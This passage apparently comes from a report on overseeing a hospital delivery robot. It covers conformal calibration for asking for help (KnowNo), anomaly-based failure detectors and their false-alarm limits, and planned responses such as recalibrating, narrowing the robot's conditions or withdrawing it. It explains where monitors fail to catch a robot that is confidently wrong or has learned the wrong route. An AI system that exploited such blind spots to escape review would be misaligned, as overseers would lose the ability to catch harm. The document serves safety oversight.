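This probability is an average over both the calibration examples and the new situation, as if many hospitals each labelled their own 19 examples and then gave one instruction. A single hospital that keeps using the same examples could do worse. With 19 examples, 1 calibration set in 100 would keep the right option less than about 63% of the time. With 400, the number that Ren and colleagues use, the figure is about 81%. They therefore calibrate more strictly. By their formula, calibrating on 400 examples for an 11% error rate keeps the right option at least 85% of the time for 99% of calibration sets.

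The guarantee doesn't hold separately for each type of instruction. If 10% of the hospital's instructions concern medicines, the robot could get all of those wrong and still meet an 85% target. The guarantee also assumes that new situations come from the same distribution as the examples, and that people answer the robot's questions correctly.

In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, a robot using KnowNo chose an acceptable plan 87% of the time, compared with 62% when it never asked for help. It asked for help in 67% of cases. It completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan but not whether the robot can carry it out. A current language model would probably need less help, but the guarantee would have the same limits.

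The calibration takes little time to renew. Labelling 400 examples took about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones. When Ren and colleagues switched to a different language model, the system still met its target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases. A hospital could therefore recalibrate after every update and use the rate of help requests to judge whether the new model suits the job.

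### Detecting failure while the robot works

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a failure detector for robots that learn by imitating people. The detector learns what successful runs look like and scores how unusual each moment of a new run is. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, which is set by conformal prediction and varies during the task. If conditions stay the same, the developer can cap the rate at which successful runs set off false alarms.

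Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged as failures. By this measure, the best version reached about 76% on average in simulation and 74% on real robot arms that folded towels and cleaned up spills. These figures come from whichever scoring method did best in each setting, so a developer who had to choose one in advance would probably do worse.

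A balanced accuracy of 76% could mean that the detector catches 62% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 10%, or 82% with a rate of 30%. Even at the 10% rate, if 1 run in 100 fails, only about 6% of the alarms would be real, and staff might soon ignore them.

The detector is also less reliable in new conditions. When the researchers replaced the white and grey towels from training with a green one, or crumpled the towel before the start, most scoring methods did worse, and some flagged nearly every run. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new setting helped, but someone has to collect those runs first.

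### A normal run can still be the wrong one

A detector for failures or novel situations doesn't detect when what the agent has learned differs from what people want. Suppose the delivery robot learned from demonstrations that always used route A.

| Trip | Detector | What people think |
|---|---|---|
| It drops the parcel | Alarm | It went wrong |
| It takes B, which has new flooring | Probably an alarm | It did the right thing |
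| It takes A, as in training | No alarm | It took the wrong route |

Xu and colleagues' experiments provide no evidence on the third row, because they use successful demonstrations to define what is normal. Ren and colleagues provide some evidence from a test in which a robot sorted toy food for a simulated person whose preferences it only partly knew. The robot chose the right plan in 76% of trials when it could ask for help and in 41% when it couldn't. But their method, KnowNo, detects doubt about what a person wants, so a robot that is confidently wrong doesn't ask. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues' test of whether a person's behaviour fits any candidate reward comes closer to detecting disagreement, but the evidence for it comes from two small studies.

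People therefore still have to review what the robot does. If they would object to 1% of trips, a random sample of 300 records, one-twentieth of a month's trips, has a 95% chance of including at least one such trip. Regular reviews can also reveal that people's preferences have changed, which comparisons with old demonstrations cannot do.

### When to test again, narrow the conditions or withdraw

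The hospital could agree on its responses before the robot starts work.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| An update to the reward, planner or language model | Repeat the tests and calibration before the new version carries parcels |
| A new wing, task or group of users | Treat it as outside the operating conditions until tests there are complete |
| Far more alarms or questions than usual | Go back to fewer corridors or hours while staff look for the cause |
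| A mild side effect | Teach the robot a penalty or change the surroundings, then check its routes |
| A serious harm or near miss | Stop the robot until someone has explained the event |

The hospital needs to define "far more than usual" in advance. If the robot normally asks for help on 20% of its 200 daily trips, and the trips are independent, it would ask for help on more than 57 trips in a day by chance less than once a year.

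The hospital can also narrow the conditions one task at a time. Bharadhwaj's specification sheet would suit this, but its illustrative score of 0.87 varies by 0.11 between auditors, so a later score of 0.80 could reflect a change of auditors rather than a change in the robot. The hospital should use the same auditors each time, or have new auditors also score some old recordings.

When the possible harm is serious, the hospital should respond sooner than statistics alone would justify. If the robot entered the loading bay at the accepted rate of once a year, there would be an 8% chance of at least one entry in any given month and a 0.3% chance of two or more. One entry is weak evidence that the rate is too high, while two in a month are strong evidence. But waiting for the second would leave the bay staff at risk, so the hospital should stop the robot after the first and lock the bay door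 before restarting it. If nobody can explain the entry and the door can't be locked, the hospital should withdraw the robot from that floor.
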